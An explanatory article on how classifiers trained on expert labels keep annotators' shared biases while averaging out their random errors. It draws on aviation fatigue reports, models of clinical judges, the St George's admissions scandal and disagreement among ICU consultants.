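# How Classifiers Trained on Expert Labels Learn the Experts' Biases

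## What experts are asked to label, and how their labels can err

A supervised classifier is a program that learns from examples people have already sorted into categories, then sorts new cases into the same categories. Developers train classifiers to pick out tumours in medical scans and abusive posts on social networks. Aviation analysts, who receive thousands of incident reports a year and read many of them themselves, could use one to find reports of incidents in which fatigue played a part.

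Each training example pairs a case with a label, the answer someone gave for that case. During training, the program produces a score for each case, and the training software compares the score with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next score a little closer. After many rounds, developers run the program on cases that nobody has labelled. Training doesn't check the labels against what happened in the cockpit or the patient's actual condition, so a program can match the labels closely and still get the underlying question wrong wherever the experts did.

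Machine-learning researchers often call a set of labels "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object that the phrase hides human choices, such as which sources to trust and which categories to offer. They write that developers tend to treat the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor that registers facts without judging them. Radiologists fit neither description, because they disagree with one another about the same image, and one radiologist may assess an image differently on a second reading.

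### From construct to training example

Suppose a first officer reports that the crew descended below its assigned altitude near the end of a night flight, and adds that both pilots were tired. The airline's safety office wants to know whether fatigue contributed to the incident. Fatigue's contribution is the construct, the thing the office wants to detect, as distinct from anyone's label for it. The term comes from the social sciences. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply it to abstractions such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, which researchers cannot measure directly and must infer from what they can observe. They call the chosen method of inference an operationalization, and they warn that computer scientists tend to confuse it with the construct.

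Much of the operationalization in expert labelling is set out in a taxonomy and a codebook. The taxonomy is the set of categories annotators choose from, and the codebook defines those categories and gives rules for applying them. NASA's *Human Factors Handbook* (2023; version 1.4, marked as a draft) combines both. Investigators work through a checklist of factors and tick all that apply. Code PP209 covers mental fatigue, including shortened sleep and exhaustion from a high tempo of operations. Code PP226 covers physical fatigue from overexertion. Each applies only when the condition "contributes to an event", but neither definition specifies what evidence would establish that it did.

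The annotator, the person or model that assigns the labels, has to fill that gap. An expert annotator is one chosen for knowledge of the field. NASA requires members of its human factors task force to score at least 70% on a certification exam, and it instructs reviewers to read witness statements, training records and related documents before coding an event.

*Investigating the Possible Contribution of Fatigue to Pipeline Mishaps* (Miller, 2011) describes a method that shows how much judgement remains. It is adapted in part from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigator first establishes whether the operator was susceptible to fatigue. Less than about 21 hours of good sleep in the preceding 72 hours counts, as does more than 16 hours awake, or a mishap between about 2 and 6 a.m. The investigator then checks whether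 the operator behaved as tired people do, for example by skipping parts of a task or responding late. Miller finds a "reasonable probability" that fatigue caused or contributed to the mishap only when both conditions hold.

An analyst with only the first officer's report cannot carry out this test properly, because she has no sleep history. The report describes a missed altitude, which could have many causes besides fatigue, and includes a remark about being tired. She ticks "fatigue". The developers receive the text of the report and a 1 in the fatigue column, with no record of her doubts or the missing sleep history.

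### Four reasons why labels differ

The analyst's label of 1 may differ from the construct, or from a colleague's label, for several reasons. The simplest is random error, which follows no pattern in the cases. She may have ticked the wrong box or skimmed a paragraph late in the afternoon. If she saw the same report again next week, she would probably label it correctly.

Annotator bias is a consistent difference between an annotator's labels and what the labels are meant to measure. For example, an analyst who flew night freight for years might tag fatigue on almost every report from a night flight, whatever went wrong. He would give the same answer if he reviewed a report again. Comparing his labels with a colleague's would show that they disagree, but not who is right.

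When all or most annotators share a bias, they agree with one another but make the same errors. The cause may be common training, office habit or a written rule. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used data set of mushrooms, labelled edible or poisonous from a field guide. Its makers labelled every mushroom of unknown edibility poisonous. That is a sound rule for people picking mushrooms, but some of those labels may be false, and later users cannot tell which because the data set does not preserve the original category. Similarly, the makers of a catalogue of impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image from before the impact and one from after it, so they probably labelled some fresh craters "not fresh" because they lacked an earlier image.

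The last reason is human label variation, in which annotators disagree because a case has more than one defensible reading, not because anyone has made a mistake. Some writers also use the term for careless disagreement. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example of one annotator who always rates "You're being ridiculous" as offensive and another who never does, each of whom stands by the answer on review. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that annotation projects usually try to minimise such variation because they assume a single truth exists, and so neglect cases with several plausible answers.

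Experts can disagree about fatigue in the same way, even after a full investigation. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The NTSB's board members had the same evidence but disagreed about whether fatigue had contributed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. The chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted fatigue listed as a contributing factor, citing the crew's sleep deficits and the time of day. Robert Sumwalt replied that a crew can be fatigued without fatigue having affected its performance, and his view prevailed.

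An annotator labeling whether fatigue contributed to this accident could find support for either answer. In testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Aviation Safety* (2010), Hersman gave the board's four official contributing factors, which include the crew's failure to monitor airspeed but not fatigue. Yet the board's recommendations address fatigue, and Hersman's written statement places it among the "safety issues that were factors in this accident". The abstract of the NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), also lists fatigue as a safety issue. An annotator would enter a 0 if they copied the official factors, but a 1 if they worked from Hersman's statement.

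Whether one of those labels is wrong depends on what the two board members disagreed about. If they disagreed about whether a rested crew would have noticed the falling airspeed, one of them was wrong, even if no evidence could ever show which. But they may have disagreed about what "contributing" requires. Miller accepts susceptibility together with behaviour consistent with fatigue, and a crew that stops monitoring its airspeed arguably shows such behaviour. Sumwalt's objection implies a stricter standard. If they disagreed about the standard, each could be correct by his or her own, and there is no single right answer until someone chooses between them.

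Jacobs and Wallach draw the same distinction in general terms, separating disputes about how to measure an agreed construct from disputes about what the construct is. They regard the second kind as disputes about values, and they advise stating which understanding one has adopted. This helps a lot with fatigue. Once the codebook defines what counts as contributing, most cases have an answer again, although the answer depends on a chosen definition rather than a discovery.

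The idea that a label can be wrong applies less to offensiveness, because annotators' reactions are a large part of what one wants to know. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and concludes that the field routinely mistakes legitimate differences between people for noise. Its evidence includes a finding that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. This finding doesn't show whether those annotators perceive something that others miss or apply a lower threshold, and annotator bias would also produce a pattern in who disagrees.

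### Reliability and validity

Social scientists assess any measurement for reliability and validity, and both apply to labels. Labels are reliable if repeating the labelling would give the same result, and valid if they capture the construct they are meant to measure.

Jacobs and Wallach introduce the difference with a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

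reading = true height + error

When a person's height is measured many times with an accurate ruler, the errors scatter around zero, and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by a larger amount. Averaging more profiles does not remove the excess, because the errors tend to be in the same direction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, makes the usual distinction that random errors are a matter of reliability and systematic errors a matter of validity.

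To test reliability, Jacobs and Wallach emphasise repeating a measurement over time. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the scores were a poor measure of it. The equivalent for expert labels is to give an analyst the same report again some months later. A second check, inter-rater reliability, measures agreement between different annotators. Jacobs and Wallach leave it out of their framework as less relevant to quantitative methods, but it is hard to do without when people produce the labels. It can also reveal some systematic bias. The former freight pilot would easily pass a repeat test because his bias is consistent, but that bias lowers his agreement with colleagues. Neither check would reveal a bias that the whole office shares.

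Validity takes more work to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree, for which one gathers evidence. Several of the aspects translate directly into questions about a fatigue label:

- Does the label cover the whole construct, including fatigue that the pilots never noticed?
- Does it pick up something else as well, such as how candid the reporter was?
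- Does it go along with facts that played no part in the labelling, such as hours awake?
- Does it agree with other measures of fatigue whose validity someone has already established?

The answer to the last question can be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a score for the risk of reoffending built on arrest records will probably correlate with other scores built on arrest records. All of these scores miss crimes that led to no arrest, so their agreement does not show that they measure reoffending accurately.

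A measure can be highly reliable and still not be valid. Some American health systems used software to choose patients for extra care, on the principle that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care instead of the patient's need. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the construct because it is easier to obtain. It is reliable because adding up the same bills twice gives the same total. But patients with poor access to care run up smaller bills for the same illness. In one such model, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, far fewer than known differences in health would suggest.

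### An invented set of 1,000 incident reports

An invented data set of 1,000 incident reports can illustrate how these problems carry over from the label to the trained model. In this example, the question of whether fatigue contributed to an incident always has one right answer, so human label variation does not arise. Some reports mention that someone was tired, and others do not.

| | Report mentions tiredness | Report does not mention tiredness | Total |
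|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue contributed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Fatigue did not contribute | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The 80 reports in the top row that do not mention tiredness might come from pilots who did not recognise their own fatigue or preferred not to admit it. Morris, Wiedbusch and Gunzelmann (2018), in *Fatigue incident antecedents, consequences, and aviation operational risk management resources*, found that fatigue was almost twice as likely to appear in real reports as a secondary factor as a primary one. This gives some reason to expect such omissions, since reporters can easily leave out fatigue when they are focused on something else. The 40 reports in the bottom row that do mention tiredness might come from crews who remarked on a long day, although a faulty instrument would have misled them even if they had been well rested.

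The analysts in the example see only the text. They tag a report "fatigue" if it mentions tiredness and leave the tag off otherwise. This rule is understandable, because a mention of tiredness is real evidence and takes seconds to spot, while sleep histories are missing. Since every analyst follows the rule without error, the whole difference between their tags and the construct is shared bias.

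## Why training removes random error but keeps systematic judgement

Suppose the airline's safety office drops the mention rule and gives its analysts sleep histories and duty rosters, so they can tell in every case whether fatigue contributed. But they are in a hurry and enter the wrong tag on a random 15% of reports. Among the 1,000 reports, they miss 30 of the 200 fatigue cases and tag 120 of the 800 others, so about 41% of the reports with a fatigue tag are tagged wrongly.

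The hurried analysts mislabelled 150 reports, compared with 120 for the mention rule. A developer can still train a nearly faultless classifier on the analysts' labels, as long as the reports contain enough detail to tell the cases apart, whereas a classifier trained on the mention rule's tags will repeat all 120 errors.

### What random error does to the scores

Most classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1. Training moves the score towards the share of similar cases labelled 1, so an ideally trained classifier would give 0.6 to a kind of report that annotators tag 60% of the time. That share is written P(label = 1 | x), where x is the classifier's input, here the text of a report. The safety office would rather know P(true = 1 | x), the share of such reports in which fatigue really contributed.

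Let a be the rate at which annotators miss a true case, and b the rate at which they tag a false one. A report can end up with a 1 in two ways. Either fatigue contributed and the annotator caught it, which has probability (1 − a) · P(true = 1 | x), or fatigue did not contribute and the annotator tagged the report anyway, which has probability b · (1 − P(true = 1 | x)). Adding the two and collecting terms gives:

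P(label = 1 | x) = (1 − a − b) · P(true = 1 | x) + b

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the formula in the same way. In this form, the formula requires a and b to be the same for every report, whatever its text contains.

For the hurried analysts, a and b are both 0.15, so the formula becomes 0.7 · P(true = 1 | x) + 0.15. A report that clearly involves fatigue scores 0.85 instead of 1, and one that clearly does not scores 0.15 instead of 0. Scores for doubtful reports change less. A report with a 60% chance of being a fatigue case scores 0.57, and one with a 50% chance stays at 0.5. The errors move scores towards 0.5 but never past it, so a developer who flags every report above 50% makes the same decisions as she would with perfect labels.

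This works only while a and b add up to less than 1. If the analysts tossed coins, both rates would be 50%, the first term would vanish, and every report would score 0.5. With more than two categories, even more of the labels can be wrong, because the errors scatter over several alternatives and the right label can remain the most common. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise* that with ten categories and evenly spread errors, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong before the best answer changes. When they flipped the labels on pictures of handwritten digits, test accuracy stayed close to the best attainable until roughly that point and then collapsed.

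All of this assumes enough data. If a classifier judges a clear-cut report by copying the label of the single most similar report in its training set, it will be wrong 15% of the time. If it takes the majority label of five similar reports, it will be wrong less than 3% of the time, and with 25 it will almost never be wrong.

The training method also has to pool similar cases instead of memorising each one, and large neural networks are prone to memorise. Zhu and colleagues found that a standard image network steadily lost accuracy as they added wrong labels. They got much better results by taking a network that had learned to describe images without labels and fitting only a simple classifier on top. The classifier was right on 95.7% of test images when they used a version of a ten-category set of small photographs in which human annotators had got 40% of the labels wrong.

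Some methods cannot overcome random label errors, however much data they get. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) simulated two overlapping groups, one nine times as large as the other, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. The lowest possible error rate was 7.0%. Two common methods stayed fairly close to it, particularly with large samples. A third, linear discriminant analysis, did not close the gap as the data grew. It draws its boundary from the average position and the size of each labelled group, and the flipped labels distort both. The usual claim that random error cancels out therefore applies to the best fit to the labels, which a particular program may not reach.

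### Unequal error rates

Annotators usually miss true cases and wrongly tag false ones at different rates. Suppose the analysts miss 40% of fatigue cases and wrongly tag 5% of the others, still at random. The formula becomes 0.55 · P(true = 1 | x) + 0.05. A clear fatigue case now scores 0.60 and a clear non-case 0.05. A report with an even chance of being a fatigue case, where the cutoff should fall, scores 0.325.

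In general, the right threshold is (1 − a + b) / 2. A developer who leaves it at 50% will flag a report only if the true probability of fatigue is above about 82%, so she will miss many less obvious cases. If the analysts missed 60% of fatigue cases, as they might if they habitually left out applicable labels, even the clearest case would score only 0.40 and the classifier would flag nothing.

The damage is easy to repair in principle, because the errors don't change the order of the scores. A report more likely to involve fatigue still scores higher than a less likely one. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper from gamma-ray astronomy, notes that the only remaining difficulty is finding the threshold. That requires some knowledge of a and b, neither of which can be estimated from the labels alone without further assumptions. A modest number of cases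 with known answers would be enough to estimate them.

### When the error rate depends on the case

The 40% and 5% figures are the mention rule's overall error rates. These errors do not fall at random, so the formula with constant rates doesn't apply, and the developer can't recover the truth by lowering the threshold to 0.325.

Cannings and colleagues give a more general version of the formula in which the two rates may differ from one x to the next. For reports that mention tiredness, the analysts never miss a fatigue case and always tag a false one, so a = 0 and b = 1. For reports that do not mention it, they miss every fatigue case and never tag a false one, so a = 1 and b = 0. Either way a + b = 1, and the term containing the truth drops out:

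P(label = 1 | x) = b(x), which is 1 if the report mentions tiredness and 0 if it does not

The best possible fit to the labels is the analysts' rule. Lowering the threshold changes nothing because every score is 0 or 1, and adding data doesn't help because a million reports tagged the same way would produce the same fit. The classifier matches the analysts' tags on every report, but it is right about what happened on the flights in 88% of reports, finding 120 of the 200 fatigue cases and raising 40 false alarms.

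*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every x, so that the label carries information about the truth in each kind of case, not just on average. The mention rule meets this condition on average, with error rates of 40% and 5% adding up to 45%, but fails it in each kind of report taken separately.

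The harm depends on what other clues the reports contain. If a mention of tiredness were the only clue, the mention rule would be the best anyone could do from the text, since fatigue contributed in 75% of the reports that mention tiredness and in under 10% of the rest. But reports contain other clues. Suppose one of the 80 unmentioned cases describes a crew that had been up since three in the morning and then missed two radio calls. With correct labels, a classifier could learn that such details point to fatigue. In the analysts' data, every such report is labelled 0 unless someone also wrote the word "tired", so the classifier learns that early starts and missed calls do not matter.

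Zhu and colleagues measure the loss for each kind of case with two possible answers by dividing how far the label probability is from 50% by how far the true probability is from 50%. If the two probabilities are on opposite sides of 50%, they set the result to zero. With 15% random error, the result is 0.7 for every report. Now suppose the details of the report from the crew that had been up since three make fatigue 90% likely. The probability of a fatigue label is 0, which is on the other side of 50%, so the result is zero.

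They prove that no method trained only on the labels can guarantee good results on such cases. In the worst case, such a method can do no better than guess, and one that follows the labels, as ordinary training does, gets these cases wrong more often than not. But if the most likely label is also the most likely true answer for every kind of case, the classifier that best predicts the labels also best predicts the truth. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls label errors that meet this condition class-preserving and shows that no weaker condition would be enough.

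The mention rule is an extreme example, since real annotators make exceptions. Suppose that when a report doesn't mention tiredness, the analysts still tag 30% of the fatigue cases and never tag a false one. When a report does mention it, they tag every fatigue case and 90% of the others. Clear cases without a mention now score 0.30 if fatigue contributed and 0 if it didn't. Those with a mention score 1.00 and 0.90. The scores still carry some information about whether fatigue contributed, but no single threshold separates the fatigue cases from the rest. A threshold of 0.15 catches the fatigue cases without a mention, but also flags every report in which a well-rested crew mentioned being tired. A threshold of 0.95 avoids those false alarms but misses the fatigue cases without a mention. The developer would need a separate threshold for each kind of report, which she would think of only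 if she already suspected that mentions of tiredness were causing the errors.

### One annotator's bias among many

A bias that most annotators do not share behaves much like random error. Suppose the former freight pilot, with his habit of tagging night flights, is one of five analysts, the other four label correctly, and the office hands out reports at random. Night flights where fatigue played no part then get a fatigue tag about 20% of the time, so a classifier with a 50% threshold does not tag them. If three of the five analysts share his habit, the figure is 60% and the classifier does tag them.

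The way the office assigns flights also affects what the classifier learns. If the one analyst in five who has this habit gets all the night flights because he knows them best, the classifier is trained only on his tags for those flights and learns his habit as the rule.

Training followed by a threshold thus amounts to a vote among the annotators on each kind of case. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found the same effect in chess. They trained language models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site. Two of the models, trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300 respectively, played at a level of about 1500, but only when the researchers made them choose their most probable move nearly every time. A model that picks moves in the proportions it has learned also reproduces the players' blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove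 that under their assumptions such a model cannot beat the best of the experts it learned from. In classification, applying the threshold corresponds to choosing the most probable move. Without it, a classifier that answered "fatigue" on a random 85% of clear fatigue cases would make slips exactly as often as the hurried analysts.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in this group's moves than in those of weaker players. They suggest that weaker players blunder in many different ways, so their blunders cancel out, and that this happens less in the stronger group. However, three models are not many to base an explanation on.

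In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors by simulating the experts. They invented a web of facts about fictional people and places, and each expert knew a random part of it and held false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were independent by design. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote isn't guaranteed to be right.

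### Models of a single judge

Psychologists worked out much of this decades before language models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) suspected that a formula imitating an expert could be more accurate than the expert, because experts are inconsistent. A clinician who is bored, tired or distracted may judge the same case differently on two occasions. These fluctuations can only lower the clinician's accuracy, and a formula doesn't have them.

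Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from their scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The ratings used an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Each patient had already been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, but the psychologists did not see the diagnoses. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. He then compared both the psychologist's ratings and the formula's results with the diagnoses.

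The formula did better than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases. The margin was small, with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built each formula on a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it still did better in 72% of the comparisons, so the advantage did not depend on testing the formulas on the patients used to build them.

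An equation in the paper splits the formula's advantage into a gain and a loss:

advantage = G · Re · (1 − Rs) − C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

Rs measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge, and Re measures how well a weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, so it captures any valid insight of the judge's that a weighted sum cannot express. The first term is the formula's gain from being consistent, and the second is its loss from omitting that insight. For the average psychologist, Rs was 0.77, Re 0.46, G 0.68 and C 0.08. The gain is therefore about 0.072 and the loss about 0.046, which leaves a net advantage of about 0.026, close to the 0.028 that Goldberg reports.

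He also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists and modelled the average. This time the formula did slightly worse than the ratings it was modelling, at 0.33 against 0.35. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more, and it still left out the insights it could not express.

Goldberg quotes a warning about this method from a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser. If the judges share a misconception about what some piece of information is worth, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. The model leaves out the judge's occasional slips but keeps any errors in his policy. A human judge who gives too much weight to one questionnaire score will sometimes overlook that score on a busy afternoon, while the formula gives it too much weight every time.

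Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, added a comparison that makes Goldberg's result less impressive. If a model of a judge succeeds because it distils the judge's expertise, it should beat a formula with no expertise in it. To test this, Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five studies. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that a better exam score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

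| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

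The models of judges beat the judges in all five studies, but clearly beat random weights only in the last. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. Almost any consistent formula that weights the facts in the right direction will do well.

The fourth row, where the judges were a graduate admissions committee, is the most instructive about bias. Modelling the committee raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.25, presumably by removing its inconsistency, but random weights reached 0.39. The committee's weighting of the evidence seems to have been worse than a random one, and the model kept that weighting. Dawes could use only 23 students for the committee's own figure, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but random weights also did better in the third row. A model that outperforms the experts may therefore still reproduce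 their errors of judgement.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wanted to save himself and his colleagues the work of reading applications. The school received 2,000 or more a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* and other accounts, and assessors rejected about three-quarters of them without an interview. About 70% of interviewed applicants received an offer, so the paper screening largely decided who trained as a doctor there. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates and wrote a program to imitate them. He also hoped the program would make the process fairer by treating every applicant alike.

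Franglen wrote and adjusted the program's rules by hand, whereas training today uses software to fit weights to a file of past decisions. But like a modern developer, he was trying to match human assessors' decisions. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that he modified the program until its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. IEEE Spectrum describes the figure as the share of gradings on which the program and the human assessors agreed in a 1979 trial, when both graded the same applications. The school's administrators took this result as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

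In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found that the program used surname and place of birth to class applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", because the application form did not ask about race. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, and the school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

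The editorial cites the 90–95% match as evidence that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected bias already in the system. Agreement with the selectors had persuaded the school to rely on the program, but that agreement included their discrimination. Franglen had told an earlier internal review that the suspect rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects.

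Neither account establishes whether automation made discrimination at St George's worse. An assessor might have marked down foreign names on some days and not on others, while the program did so every time, but nobody seems to have measured how consistent the assessors were. The school admitted a larger share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools (12%, compared with 5% at Westminster, for example). It may have been caught because anyone who opened the program could find the deductions in its code, whereas the assessors' habits at other schools left no such record. A modern neural network would be harder to investigate because what it has learned is spread across many internal numbers, with no single line of code that deducts 15 points.

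### Eleven consultants, eleven classifiers

St George's had one program for the whole panel. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate classifier for each expert, so we can see how much the choice of expert changes the result.

The experts, 11 intensive-care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow, each labelled the same 60 hourly patient records on a five-point scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record consisted of the patient's adrenaline and noradrenaline doses, heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and the oxygen content of the air they were breathing. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 for this stage, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The abstract links this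 figure to the internal validation of the models, so it is not entirely clear whether it describes the consultants' own labels or their classifiers' answers.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on each consultant's labels. They ran all 11 classifiers on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The average kappa between two classifiers was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Other kinds of classifier gave comparable results. The 11 classifiers agreed less on the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than on those who died (0.267), though the consultants had used the label E so rarely that the researchers draw few conclusions from the second figure.

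Consultants C2 and C8 show how a personal habit passes into a classifier. Each consultant's classifier reproduced that consultant's labels comparatively well. C8 had placed 36.7% of the records in the middle category, C, and 1.7% in E, while C2 had placed only 3.3% in C and 10.0% in E. On the Bern records, C8's classifier assigned C to 12.5% of patients and E to 1.5%, while C2's assigned C to 1.4% and E to 11.2%. The kappa between the two classifiers was 0.27. A hospital that happened to ask C8 for labels would have got a classifier that rarely recognised a patient in extreme danger.

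These percentages represent very few records. C8's 1.7% is one patient out of 60. A classifier can't learn much about the most severe category from a single example, and C8 might have used that category three or four times in another batch of 60.

The study's main result is open to doubt. It attributes the low agreement between classifiers chiefly to differences in the consultants' judgement, but it doesn't measure how much two classifiers trained on the same consultant's labels would differ. If consultant C8 had labelled the records again a few months later, some labels would have changed, and with 60 records in five categories, a handful of changes could noticeably alter a classifier's behaviour. All the consultants saw the same records, which rules out the choice of patients as a reason their classifiers differ, but labelling slips could still be one.

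Slips or missing information seem to have played a part. When the researchers tested each consultant's classifier on records held back from training, the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, so even the best classifier failed to reproduce about a quarter of its own consultant's labels. A fair test would train two classifiers per consultant, on labels from separate occasions, and compare agreement within consultants with agreement between them. Sylolypavan and colleagues had no repeated labels but say they plan to collect some. Until then, the kappa of 0.255 is best read as the combined effect of different policies and small-sample instability. C2 and C8 suggest that the policies account for part of it.

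To handle such disagreement, Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking how learnable each expert's labels are and excluding the least learnable before forming a consensus. They trained one classifier on the majority label of all 11 consultants. On the Bern records, its F1 score, which here equals the share of correct answers, was 0.254. A second classifier, trained on the majority label of only the consultants whose own classifiers scored above 0.7 on held-back records, scored 0.438.

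The improvement is large but hard to interpret. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was A for a patient who left alive or E for one who died. Since each group made up half of the test records, a program that always answered A would have scored 0.5, higher than both. The scoring also penalised any classifier that favoured the middle categories. The paper singles out C2, C4 and C8 as highly learnable, and the classifiers for C2 and C4 identified the most live discharges. A consensus that gives those two a lot of weight may have done better only because it answered A more often.

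A second experiment in the same paper supports this suspicion. The researchers followed 1,064 Bern patients over their last five hours in intensive care and averaged each classifier's answers on a scale from 1 (for A) to 5 (for E). With strict cut-offs, where only an average of exactly 1 counted as a prediction of live discharge, the more learnable consultants again tended to have more accurate classifiers (a correlation of 0.64). With looser cut-offs, where any average up to 3 counted, all the classifiers improved, the selected consensus was only slightly better than the full one, and the correlation became −0.51. If learnability reflected good judgement, the correlation should not change sign with the scoring rule.

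A more basic objection is that a developer who keeps the expert whose labels are easier to learn may keep the less accurate one. Suppose that, for the invented reports, one analyst uses the mention rule while another telephones every crew, reconstructs their sleep and labels every report correctly. If a mention of tiredness is the only clue in the text, a classifier can reproduce the first analyst's labels perfectly but can match the second analyst's on only 88% of reports, because her labels depend on facts that the text leaves out.

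A classifier can easily learn a simple rule even when the rule is wrong. If it has trouble learning an expert's labels, the expert may be careless, or she may be using information the classifier doesn't have. In 1970, Goldberg hoped to identify the best psychologist without knowing the diagnoses, by checking how well a formula could predict each psychologist's ratings. He found no relationship between how predictable the ratings were and how accurate they were.

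## How overlapping and changing categories produce inconsistent labels

Two careful experts who know everything about a case can still label it differently when more than one category in the taxonomy is correct but the form accepts only one.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a taxonomy of the human causes of accidents, is a well-documented example from aviation. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it and first tried it on military aviation accidents. Mines, railways and hospitals have since used it. Analysts break an accident into causal factors, each a short statement of something that went wrong, and assign each factor to one of 19 categories. The categories are grouped into four tiers, from the person at the controls to the top of the organisation.

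| Tier | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error; decision error; perceptual error; routine violation; exceptional violation |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental state; adverse physiological state; physical or mental limitations; communication, coordination and planning; fitness for duty |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violation |
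| Organizational influences | Resource management; organizational climate; organizational process |

Fatigue can fall under at least four categories in this table. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) classifies mental fatigue as an adverse mental state and physical fatigue as an adverse physiological state. Breaking crew rest rules comes under fitness for duty. Giving the crew too little opportunity to rest counts as a planned inappropriate operation by their supervisors.

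Ergai asked 125 safety professionals to choose one category for a supervisor who "was mentally tired after working two shifts". Three-quarters chose adverse mental state, 11% chose adverse physiological state and 6% chose planned inappropriate operations. Ergai suggests that some respondents overlooked the word "mentally". Most incident reports wouldn't contain that word.

Another statement described a construction worker who smoked marijuana on the job without management's knowledge. Just under half of the coders chose exceptional violation, the intended answer, while 31% chose one of the two adverse states. Ergai counts those answers as a coding mistake because the coders were thinking of the drug's effects instead of the act. But the man both broke a rule and was intoxicated, and the survey let coders choose only one category.

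### Two offices and one kind of event

The invented data set has 120 reports in which fatigue contributed and the text mentions tiredness. Suppose that in each case a tight roster had kept the crew from sleeping. The airline's eastern and western offices both apply the definitions correctly, but they label these reports differently. The eastern office files the 80 it receives under adverse mental state, because the pilots were tired. The western office files the other 40 under planned inappropriate operations, because a manager approved the roster.

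If nothing in the text indicated the office, a classifier would score every report 0.67 for adverse mental state and 0.33 for planned inappropriate operations. It would therefore choose adverse mental state every time and match 80 of the 120 labels.

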